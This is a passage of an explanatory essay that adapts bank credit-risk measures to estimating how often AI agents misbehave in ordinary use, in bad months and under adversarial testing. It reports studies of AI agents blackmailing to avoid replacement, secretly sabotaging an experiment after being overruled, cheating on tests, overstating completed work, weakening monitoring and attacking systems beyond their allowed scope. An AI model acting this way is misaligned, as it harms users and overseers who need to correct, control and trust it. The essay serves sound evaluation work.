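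The support also complicates tests of expected loss. In the European data, PDs were 1.9 times the default rate in 2021, the widest gap in the eight years. Casellina and colleagues think the end of repayment holidays and guarantees may partly explain why more PDs failed the tests in 2023 and 2024. A bank that counts 2021 as an ordinary year when estimating its long-run PD will probably set it too low.

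Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-dated bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value as the Federal Reserve raised rates in 2022. The bank still ended that year with a CET1 ratio of about 12 percent, far above its requirement, because the ratio left out most of those losses. On March 9, 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

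The bank wasn't due to join the Federal Reserve's stress test until 2024, so it never took one. But the test would probably have missed the problem. Interest rates fell in the main scenarios of both 2022 and 2023, which would have raised the value of the bonds. The Levy Economics Institute still sees this gap in the 2026 scenario. A scenario with rising rates would have come closer to revealing the problem, but only if the test also counted losses on bonds the bank planned to keep and assessed whether depositors would stay, which a capital ratio alone doesn't measure.

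### Warning signs for a reviewer

None of these signs proves that a number is wrong, but each is a good reason to ask for more evidence.

| Number | Warning sign | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Defaults exceed the PD in the same rating grades year after year | The PD is too low, and bad luck is an unlikely explanation |
| Expected loss | The bank reports that a PD passed or failed without stating the correlation it assumed | The limit may be far too strict or too loose |
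| Expected loss | The data contain no recession, or only one with heavy government support | The long-run average is too low |
| Expected loss | The LGD uses only recoveries that the bank has already completed | Slow, difficult cases are missing, and they often lose more |
| Expected loss | Estimates fall when the bank is short of capital | Managers may be choosing the number they can afford |
| Unexpected loss | The bank offers a few decades without a breach as proof of the 99.9 percent level | The record would look much the same at 99 percent |
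| Unexpected loss | The correlation comes from calm years | The tail is too short |
| Unexpected loss | Risk weights are well below those of other banks that lend to the same companies | The PD or LGD may be optimistic |
| Unexpected loss | A few borrowers account for much of the lending | The formula assumes many small loans |
| Stress loss | Nobody has re-estimated the loss model since the bank's products or customers changed | The model describes loans the bank no longer makes |
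| Stress loss | Interest rates or other key variables move the same way in every scenario | The test can't find losses from the opposite movement |
| Stress loss | The result improves because of a short-term hedge that pays out in the scenario | The bank is safer in the test than in a real recession |
| Stress loss | The report gives a single loss figure with no range | The estimate looks more precise than it is |
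| Stress loss | Managers cite a pass as proof that the bank is safe, or apply it to loans it has yet to make | The conclusion goes beyond what the test covered |

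## Measuring an AI system's misbehavior rate, bad-period tail and worst case

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor or an email account. Suppose a company's agent handles one million tasks a month, and the company worries that the agent sometimes tells users it has finished work it hasn't done. The misbehavior rate is how often this happens per task in ordinary use. The bad-period tail is how many incidents could occur in an unusually bad month. The worst case is what testers can get the agent to do when they try hard. These roughly correspond to a bank's expected, unexpected and stress losses, and each needs its own method of measurement.

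All three measures count incidents without weighting them by severity. A bank multiplies its default rate by the share it loses on each default, but there is no agreed figure for the damage from a false progress report. The company should therefore count serious and trivial misbehavior separately, because one deleted database could go unnoticed in a total that includes a thousand small exaggerations.

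### Sampling ordinary use

To estimate the rate, testers draw tasks at random from the agent's real work and check each one for the misbehavior. If they find 12 incidents in 100,000 tasks, the estimated rate is 0.012%. The draw has to be random because testers who pick suspicious-looking tasks will overestimate how often ordinary users encounter the misbehavior.

They may find none at all. If the true rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of finding no incidents in n tasks is

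(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the chance of finding no incidents in n tasks to 5 percent gives an incident rate p of about 3/n. Testers who find nothing in 30,000 tasks can put a 95 percent upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the rate. If the rate were any higher, they would have had more than a 95 percent chance of finding at least one incident. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact requirement as 29,956 trials, or ten times as many for a limit of 1 in 100,000. The true rate could be zero or close to 1 in 10,000, which would mean almost 100 incidents a month for this company.

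Real tasks come in clusters, since one user may ask for nearly the same thing 25 times. Kaur corrects for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of tasks in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 30,000 tasks came from 1,200 users with 25 tasks each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor would be 3.4. The sample would be equivalent to only about 8,800 independent tasks, and the upper limit would rise to roughly 1 in 2,900.

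The limit also applies only to misbehavior that the testers know how to recognize. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched about 700,000 ChatGPT responses for new kinds of misbehavior. They assumed their automated audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, so they could reliably detect only those with rates above about 1 in 35,000. For a misbehavior they had already defined, finding none would have given a limit of about 1 in 230,000.

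### When the grader is wrong

Reading 30,000 transcripts by hand takes too long, so testers usually have another language model grade them. When misbehavior is rare, false alarms can outnumber real incidents even if the grader wrongly flags only a small share of harmless tasks. Suppose 10 of 100,000 tasks contain the misbehavior, and the grader catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other tasks. It flags about 108 tasks in total, so the measured rate is almost eleven times the true one.

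Testers can remove most of the false alarms by reading the 108 flagged transcripts. The two missed incidents are harder to find because they are among almost 100,000 transcripts that nobody has reread. Rereading a random thousand of those would probably turn up neither.

A grader that does well in an experiment may do badly on ordinary work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied AI agents that cheat on programming tasks. After Vaid revised the cheating detector, at least 99.4 percent of its flags were correct in the next six experiments. But cheating was common in those experiments. If a third of the agents cheat and the detector catches them all, 99.4 percent precision means it wrongly flags about 0.3 percent of the honest ones. If only 1 in 10,000 agents cheated and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 97 percent of the detector's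 flags would be wrong.

### Rates from real use

OpenAI has published unusually detailed rates for ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues used language models to grade real responses from GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Some of the rates were:

| Misbehavior | Incidents per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|
| Stating invented facts | 322 |
| Misrepresenting what work it completed | 259 |
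| Concealing uncertainty | 247 |
| Lying about its use of tools | 207 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 35 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 8 |

The agent company would have about 2,600 false reports of finished work a month at a rate of 259 per 100,000. But these rates come mostly from chat. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so an agent that works alone for an hour could have quite different rates.

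Williams and colleagues also tried to forecast the rates before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and graded the results. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast was for the calculator trick, which was predicted to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 but actually occurred 35 times per 100,000. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, although they did better where a rate had changed a lot.

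*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research group Transluce, covers about 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents. In a public collection, 1.9 percent of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8 percent contained a severe case of an agent overselling its success. In Transluce's own traffic, the rates were 0.0 and 0.1 percent. If the 0.0 percent means no cases in 3,671 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 1,200. That is still far below the public collection's rate of about 1 in 53, so chance can't explain the gap. A misbehavior rate therefore depends on who is using the agent and for what, as well as on the model.

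A misbehavior rate also depends on the unit used to count it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of a document from the AI company Anthropic, reports that in monitoring, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. A completion is a single output, and an agent can produce hundreds in one session. If every completion had an independent 0.01 percent chance of an incident and a session had 200 completions, about 2 percent of sessions would contain at least one incident. The rate per session would then be about 200 times the rate per completion, for the same behavior.

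Outsiders usually can't sample a company's private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 could serve as a substitute. Newer models wrote the final response in about 100,000 of these conversations, and the resulting misbehavior rates were compared with those in OpenAI's private data. For three recent models, the public-data rates were on average within about a factor of three of the private ones. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents' work than for the rest, so the method can't yet replace access to an agent's logs.

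### The one-in-a-thousand month

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the company should expect 100 incidents in a month of one million tasks. If the incidents were independent, only about one month in a thousand would have more than 131. But all the tasks run on the same model, so a faulty update could cause many incidents at once.

The Basel formula for loans can illustrate how much this matters. Put the misbehavior rate, p, in place of the probability of default, and let the shared factor stand for anything that affects all the tasks in a given month. The misbehavior rate in the one-in-a-thousand month is then

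N( (G(p) + √R × 3.090) / √(1 − R) )

R is the correlation between tasks, and for a p of 1 in 10,000, G(p) is −3.719. With a correlation of 0.2, the expression in the outer brackets is

(−3.719 + 0.4472 × 3.090) / 0.8944 = −2.613

N(−2.613) is about 0.45 percent, or 4,500 incidents. The table gives the results for three correlations, all with a long-run average of 100 incidents a month.

| Correlation between tasks | Incidents in the median month | Incidents in the one-in-1,000 month |
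|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 131 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 4,500 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 15,000 |

When the correlation is higher, bad months have more incidents and ordinary months have fewer. At 0.2, about four months in five have fewer than 100 incidents. At 0.5, most months have none, and nearly all the misbehavior falls in a few very bad months. A company that judged its agent by a typical month would therefore be most reassured when the correlation was high, which is also when its worst months would be most severe.

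This also weakens the upper limit on the misbehavior rate that testers can infer from finding no incidents. With independent tasks and a rate of 1 in 10,000, they have a 5 percent chance of finding nothing in 30,000 tasks. With a correlation of 0.2 and all 30,000 tasks taken from a median month, that chance rises to about 62 percent. Spreading the sample over many months would help more than enlarging it, much as a bank learns more from extra years of data than from extra borrowers.

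The correlations of 0.2 and 0.5 are only illustrations. A one-in-a-thousand month comes about once in 83 years on average, and developers replace their models far sooner. Between August 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI deployed the four models that Williams and colleagues studied. There is some evidence that misbehavior rates change over time. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during deployment, but a company whose agent misbehaves more after such a change still has a bad month.

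### Cheating that spreads between agents

The Basel formula links failures only through conditions that all the tasks share. If agents read each other's work, one failure can also cause another. Vaid tested this with programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated.

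Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each other's code. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose a company runs teams of 16 agents, and each agent independently has a 4 percent chance of cheating at the start. No agent cheats in about 52 percent of teams. In the other 48 percent, at least one agent cheats, and if the system accepts that agent's code and the whole team sees it, about 15 of the 16 agents will cheat in the next round. Teams would then average about 7 cheating agents in that round, but hardly any team would have 7.

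Catching a cheat doesn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. A warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 when the cheat had no label, but 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had already labeled the cheat as accepted.

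Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbors. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. Three rounds after the first cheating, 30 percent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 percent where they posted warnings. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The model also made a big difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

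This is strong evidence that failures can depend on each other, but it doesn't give the company a correlation to use in its formula. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that an honest agent couldn't pass. The numbers would probably be much lower in ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution.

### Forecasting what the sample missed

Some behaviors are too rare to appear in a test but likely to appear among millions of tasks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast them from a small sample. The method estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the behavior, instead of recording only whether the model misbehaved on a single try. A query that the model refuses 99 times in a row might still elicit the behavior one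 time in a thousand.

The highest of these probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose the top query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ in a sample of 100 queries and 10⁻³ in a sample of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, it will be 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.69 at 100,000. The top query in 100,000 would then have a probability of 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2 percent.

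The chance of at least one incident when the model answers each of n queries once is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. Many tiny probabilities can add up to near certainty, even if no single query works reliably.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Like the Basel formula, the method extends a curve beyond the data. Unlike a bank, which can't generate another thousand years of loss data, AI testers can check the forecast by generating another 90,000 queries.

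Even so, the forecast depends on just the ten highest probabilities in the sample, and it assumes that real users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. The formula also treats responses as independent once the probabilities are known. It estimates the chance of at least one incident, but not how many incidents might occur in a bad month.

### Searching for the worst case

Testers who want the worst case don't sample at random. They invent scenarios, reword prompts and keep whatever works, which researchers call elicitation. What they find depends on how long they keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 percent chance of bringing out the behavior, a tester who makes one attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

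1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 percent

Skilled testers should do even better, because they learn from their failures. A finding that testers "were able to" make an agent misbehave is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the number of attempts.

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for blackmail. It placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company with access to internal emails (Nolan 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). The emails revealed that the model was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Its only real options were to accept its replacement or threaten to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

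The 96 percent resembles a stress loss rather than a misbehavior rate, because it applies only if the scenario happens. If one in 10 million of the company's tasks resembled the scenario and its agent behaved like Claude Opus 4, the company would have a case of blackmail about every ten months, or about every 87 years if the frequency were one in a billion. We can't learn from the experiment which frequency is closer to the truth. Anthropic said it had deliberately limited the models' options and that real situations usually offer better alternatives.

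According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. A perfect score on a known test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer can train a model on similar scenarios. Anthropic found that such training reduced blackmail without improving results on a separate, broader assessment. The training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Banks similarly bought hedges that paid out in the Federal Reserve's scenario. Anthropic reports better results from teaching models the reasons for good behavior, but accepts that its audits can't yet rule out catastrophic actions in some other scenario.

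Newer searches have found other failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, built a simulated AI lab in which the agent objects to an experiment and its managers overrule it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported that it had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when a colleague asked directly. They ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models:

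| Model | Secret sabotage | Interference that the model disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| The other ten models | 0 of 200 | 2 to 13 of 20 for each model listed |

Twenty runs are enough to show that Gemini's sabotage wasn't a fluke, but its rate in this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 74 percent. A model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a rate of up to 14 percent. Lynch and colleagues also warn against using the results to rank models. They developed the scenario mainly by trying versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have led another model to commit sabotage.

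Developers sometimes describe how likely misbehavior is outside a test without giving a number. After Claude models took misaligned offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic called similar behavior "unlikely to arise in ordinary use". That may well be right, but estimating the rate would require a sample of ordinary use.

### Hard prompts and ordinary use compared

OpenAI has measured GPT-5.4 both ways. Its "Challenging Prompts" tests consist of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues list the failure rates on these prompts alongside the rates in ordinary use:

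| Disallowed content | Failures on challenging prompts | Incidents per 100,000 ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The ratio between the two columns varies by category, so no single factor converts one into the other. The failure rate on challenging prompts is about 1,200 times the ordinary rate for violence, but only about 60 times for sexual content. For non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, challenging prompts produced no failures, although ordinary users encountered some.

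The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, while the rate in ordinary use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. In the 13 cases where the ordinary rate changed by at least half, challenging prompts predicted the direction 7 times, about as well as chance, while simulations of ordinary use predicted it 12 times. Challenging prompts may still help find weaknesses, but they are a poor way to estimate how often users will encounter those weaknesses.

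### Comparing attack success rates

Testers often summarize a search with an attack success rate, the share of attacks that made the system misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing these rates is meaningful if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and estimate them accurately.

A medical trial would break the first condition if it compared survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on an old one. AI testers can make the same mistake by giving one system more chances to fail than another. Suppose two laboratories test the same agent, and each attempt to make it carry out a harmful request has a 1 percent chance of working. One laboratory tries each request once and reports a success rate of 1 percent. The other tries each request 50 times, counts the request as a success if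 any attempt works, and reports 39 percent. Both numbers are correct, but a reader could easily think they describe two very different agents.

To avoid this, Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests they are interested in, and what the attacker is allowed to do. When two attack success rates are based on different choices, both may be useful, but the system with the higher rate isn't necessarily less safe.

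The second condition fails if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose an agent never gives in, but the judge wrongly counts 1 percent of its harmless responses as successes. With 50 attempts per request, this safe agent would also get an attack success rate of 39 percent. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to be wrong, so a tester who makes many attempts needs a more accurate judge.

### What a failed search proves

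Sometimes testers search for a dangerous behavior and don't find it. How reassuring this is depends on how likely they were to find it if it was there. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the agent is dangerous and that it is acceptably safe. Let q₁ be the chance that the search elicits the behavior from a dangerous agent, and q₀ the chance that it does so from a safe one. The evidence from one failed search, measured in bits, is

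log₂( (1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁) )

One bit halves the odds that the agent is dangerous. The table starts from even odds:

| q₁ (dangerous agent) | q₀ (safe agent) | Bits per failed search | Odds of danger after one failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.93 | 0.53 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 0.999 to 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 0.11 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 | 0.67 to 1 |

In the top two rows, the search is ten times as likely to succeed against a dangerous agent as against a safe one. But if a search works half the time on dangerous agents, a failure nearly halves the odds that the agent is dangerous, while a failure barely changes those odds if the search works only one time in a thousand. It would take about 700 independent failures of the weak search to lower the odds as much as one failure of the strong search.

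The bottom two rows show why a high attack success rate isn't enough. If a search works on 90 percent of dangerous agents but also on 85 percent of safe ones, a failed search is fairly weak evidence that an agent is safe.

Kaur treats a clean result on 520 test prompts as good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, because testers would have expected about five failures at that rate. The same result is almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. When Kaur compares a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a rate of 1 in 20,000, a clean result provides 0.038 bits of evidence and a single harmful output provides 0.96 bits, about 25 times as much. For rare behavior, readers should therefore change their estimates far more after one failure in 520 prompts than after a clean result.

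To estimate q₁, testers can run the same search on a model known to have the dangerous behavior. This may overstate how well the search works on the real agent, especially if that agent recognizes that it is being tested. Estimating q₀ is harder because testers need a model known to be acceptably safe.

They also have to count searches correctly. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the previous response, has done one search, and Kaur warns against counting it as 100. With a q₁ of 50 percent and a q₀ of 5 percent, one failed search provides 0.93 bits. Counting every prompt as a separate search would give 93 bits, enough to make almost any agent look safe.

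## Using the three AI measurements for different decisions

A company that runs an AI agent has to decide how many people should review its work and what to charge for it. It also has to decide how many tasks the agent may complete before anyone checks them, and whether the agent may make payments at all. The bank rules suggest matching each decision to one of the three measurements:

| Measurement | Decisions | Reason |
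|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior rate in ordinary use | Comparing versions, staffing review, pricing, compensation | These costs recur, and over time they add up to the rate times the number of tasks |
| Bad-period tail | Limits on scale, insurance, capacity to undo the agent's work | The company has to get through a bad month, and an average doesn't reveal how bad it could be |
| Worst-case finding | Permissions, design changes, release conditions | A change can remove a danger even if nobody knows how often it would arise |

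The comparison with banking is weakest for the worst case, because a bank responds to a large stress loss mainly by holding more capital, while a company can often respond to a worst-case finding by removing one of the AI's permissions. Assigning each measurement to a different decision is only a proposal, so it is worth trying on a real model.

### Choosing a model, a limit and a permission

A hypothetical company has an agent that completes one million tasks a month. The company is considering replacing the agent's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

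OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a usable rate. OpenAI simulated deployment as it had for ChatGPT, this time with 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex. Astra and Sol each wrote a new final turn for every task, and a monitoring model graded the severity of the results. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063 percent) and Sol received 73 (0.135 percent), a difference too large to attribute to chance.

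If the company's work resembled OpenAI's, it could expect about 630 severe incidents a month with Astra and 1,350 with Sol. If each incident took half an hour to review, the company would need about two full-time reviewers with Astra and four with Sol. If each cost $400 to fix, it would need to add 25 cents to the price of a task with Astra and 54 cents with Sol. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though it had fewer flags in total, so reviewers would know to check those flags first.

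These figures could be quite inaccurate for another company. OpenAI considers the simulation more useful for judging risk inside OpenAI than outside it. The models also wrote only one new turn per task, and an agent that takes fifty turns has more chances to misbehave.

The simulation produces an average, so the company has to estimate a bad month separately. Under the Basel formula, with an illustrative correlation of 0.2 between tasks, the agent would misbehave on about 2 percent of tasks in a one-in-a-thousand month, causing nearly 20,000 incidents and $8 million in losses, compared with $250,000 in an average month. The company could insure against part of the difference, and it could limit how much work the agent does between checks. If its engineers can undo at most 5,000 incidents, it should let a new version complete no more than about 250,000 tasks before someone examines a sample.

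For the worst case, OpenAI's card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises that were extremely difficult and in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by inventing fake identities to get malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. (The institute simulated the internet too, so no real system was at risk.)

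The company should write the explicit instruction, but it must also decide whether the agent may publish code at all. Suppose this permission saves $10,000 a month and one successful attack would cost $50 million. Keeping the permission makes sense only if such attacks happen less than once in 5,000 months, or once in 5 billion tasks. No realistic sample of ordinary use could show that attacks are that rare. OpenAI's simulation produced no flags at level 4, the highest severity, but finding none in 54,218 tasks is compatible with up to 55 level 4 flags a month at this company. The company should remove the permission, even without knowing the true frequency of attacks.

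The answer would be less clear if the permission were worth $10 million a month. The company would then have to estimate how often the dangerous situation arises, or have a person approve each publication. A company can base a decision on worst-case findings alone mainly when it would lose little by giving up the permission.

### Three errors

A common error is to quote an elicited rate as a forecast. OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a tempting shortcut in systems outside the assigned target. At maximum reasoning effort and without its production safeguards, Sol attacked these off-limits systems 55.4 percent of the time. That rate is accurate for such tests, but applying it to the company's million monthly tasks would give an absurd forecast of 554,000 attacks a month.

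The opposite error is to dismiss a worst case because the rate is low. Anthropic found four incidents, involving seven runs, in which Claude models gained access to real third-party systems during hacking exercises. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

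Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but the rate was low because few of those transcripts put a model in a comparable situation. When Anthropic recreated the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time. One configuration mistake can make that situation common, so the low rate does not mean there is nothing to fix.

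Anthropic responded with the kinds of measures the assignment calls for. It hardened its test environments, set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards, and added a misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time in the recreated exercise.

The remaining error is to average results from ordinary and deliberately hard tasks into one score. Suppose agent A behaves well on 99.9 percent of ordinary tasks and 60 percent of hard ones, while agent B does so on 95 and 65 percent. Both average about 80 percent, but in a million ordinary tasks, A would misbehave about 1,000 times and B about 50,000 times. A tester could also lower both scores by adding more hard tasks, even if neither agent changed.

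An overall comparison gave little warning about Mythos 5. In June 2026, Anthropic described its behavior in tests as "roughly comparable" to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. After the incidents, Anthropic tested specifically for recklessness and for biased reasoning about whether a situation was real, and Mythos 5 did unusually badly. Relying on an overall comparison was only part of the problem, because Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again gives an overall result, a slight regression on "overall misaligned behavior". A customer can't tell from that result whether to add reviewers or remove permissions.

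### What developers publish

OpenAI mostly keeps the quantities apart in the Astra card. It reports the simulated rate separately from the elicited results, and it warns several times that failure rates on hard tests don't represent normal use. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary from the same day, uses both to support a single claim that Astra is "better aligned". The summary reports that Astra received roughly half as many severe flags as Sol, but omits the rate itself, 0.063 percent. Anyone staffing a review team needs that rate, because half of 0.135 percent and half of 13.5 percent would require teams of very different sizes.

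An earlier AINews account of OpenAI's internal monitoring also separated ordinary use from synthetic tests. The most common kinds of misbehavior each affected less than 1 percent of traffic, while sabotage had appeared only in the tests. OpenAI was monitoring tens of millions of sessions, so "less than 1 percent" could still be 100,000 incidents or more.

Anthropic's risk reports rate risk in words. In one report, Anthropic acknowledges that a model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but argues that this doesn't significantly raise the risk of serious harm. It rates the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

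A reader can't tell whether a "low" risk of catastrophe means one in a hundred or one in a million. A reasonable argument for verbal ratings is that nobody has the data to put a number on catastrophe, and an invented number would mislead people. A developer could keep the verbal rating and print the ordinary rate, the worst findings and the number of attempts beside it.

Of the three measurements, misbehavior in a bad period gets the least attention. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* notes that, apart from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, companies' risk reports had not explicitly discussed misalignment that spreads between AI systems while they are in use. If misbehavior spreads as it did in Vaid's experiments, a fleet with a low average rate of misbehavior could still have a month with a very high rate.

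### Probability, severity and reach

Counts of incidents leave out how much damage each one does. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, add this by adapting the bank formula for expected loss. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their own views. Their formula is

expected harm = PHA × SGH × BR

PHA is the probability of a harmful action and corresponds to PD. If the agent has a chance h of doing something harmful at each step and takes T steps before anyone reviews its work, then

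PHA = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

SGH, the severity given harm, which corresponds to LGD, is the size of the harm multiplied by the share the company can't recover. The recoverable share is the chance of noticing the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. BR, the "blast radius", which corresponds to EAD, is how much the action can reach.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful action at each step and takes 50 steps between reviews, so PHA is about 0.05 percent. Each exposed customer record does $20 of harm. The company notices 80 percent of cases in time and repairs 90 percent of those, so it recovers 72 percent and SGH is $5.60 per record. If the agent can reach 1,000 records, the expected harm per task is

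0.0005 × $5.60 × 1,000 = $2.80

Halving the records the agent can reach would halve this. Halving the steps between reviews would have almost the same effect. (Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the steps more than doubles the probability of harm, but their formula gives slightly less than double.)

Multiplying the three averages gives the correct expected loss only if the factors move independently. An attacker who takes over an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from reviewers and gives the agent access to more records, all at the same time. In a simulated customer-service deployment with attacks on 3 percent of sessions, Nagaraj and Lee got an expected loss of $838 by multiplying averages, but the average loss in the simulation was $1,775. Attacked sessions made up 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration, so only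 the direction of the result means much. A company could estimate reach and recovery under attack conditions, just as banks estimate LGD under downturn conditions.

### Harm that money can't repair

Nagaraj and Lee think most of the governance around bank models carries over to AI, but they argue that nothing does for AI harm what capital does for bank losses. One reason is that the harms have no common unit, since nobody has agreed how many dollars a leaked record is worth. Another is that safeguards aren't interchangeable, so a company can't use spare reviewing time as a backup the way a bank can use a dollar of capital to cover any loss. Their deepest objection is that no reserve can reverse some harms, such as the loss of privacy when data is stolen.

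The argument about units seems the weakest. Courts and insurers put prices on leaked data, and banks' operational losses already include fines and lawsuits. These prices involve judgment, but so does the choice of a 99.9 percent confidence level. For harm that compensation can settle, money set aside for a bad month, such as the $8 million in the example, works much like capital.

Irreversible harm is different, and here Nagaraj and Lee have a theorem. They measure the tail by expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a cut-off at confidence level τ. Let θ be the smallest loss from an irreversible catastrophic action, and p the chance of one per session under the worst attack considered. Without prevention, however much the company spends on review and backups,

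expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ))

In their example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59 percent and τ is 99 percent, so the shortfall is at least about $30,000, compared with the company's limit of $2,500. The simulated shortfall was about $148,000, because most catastrophic actions cost more than the $50,000 minimum. They conclude that the company has to make the action impossible, for example by never giving the agent the permission it would need.

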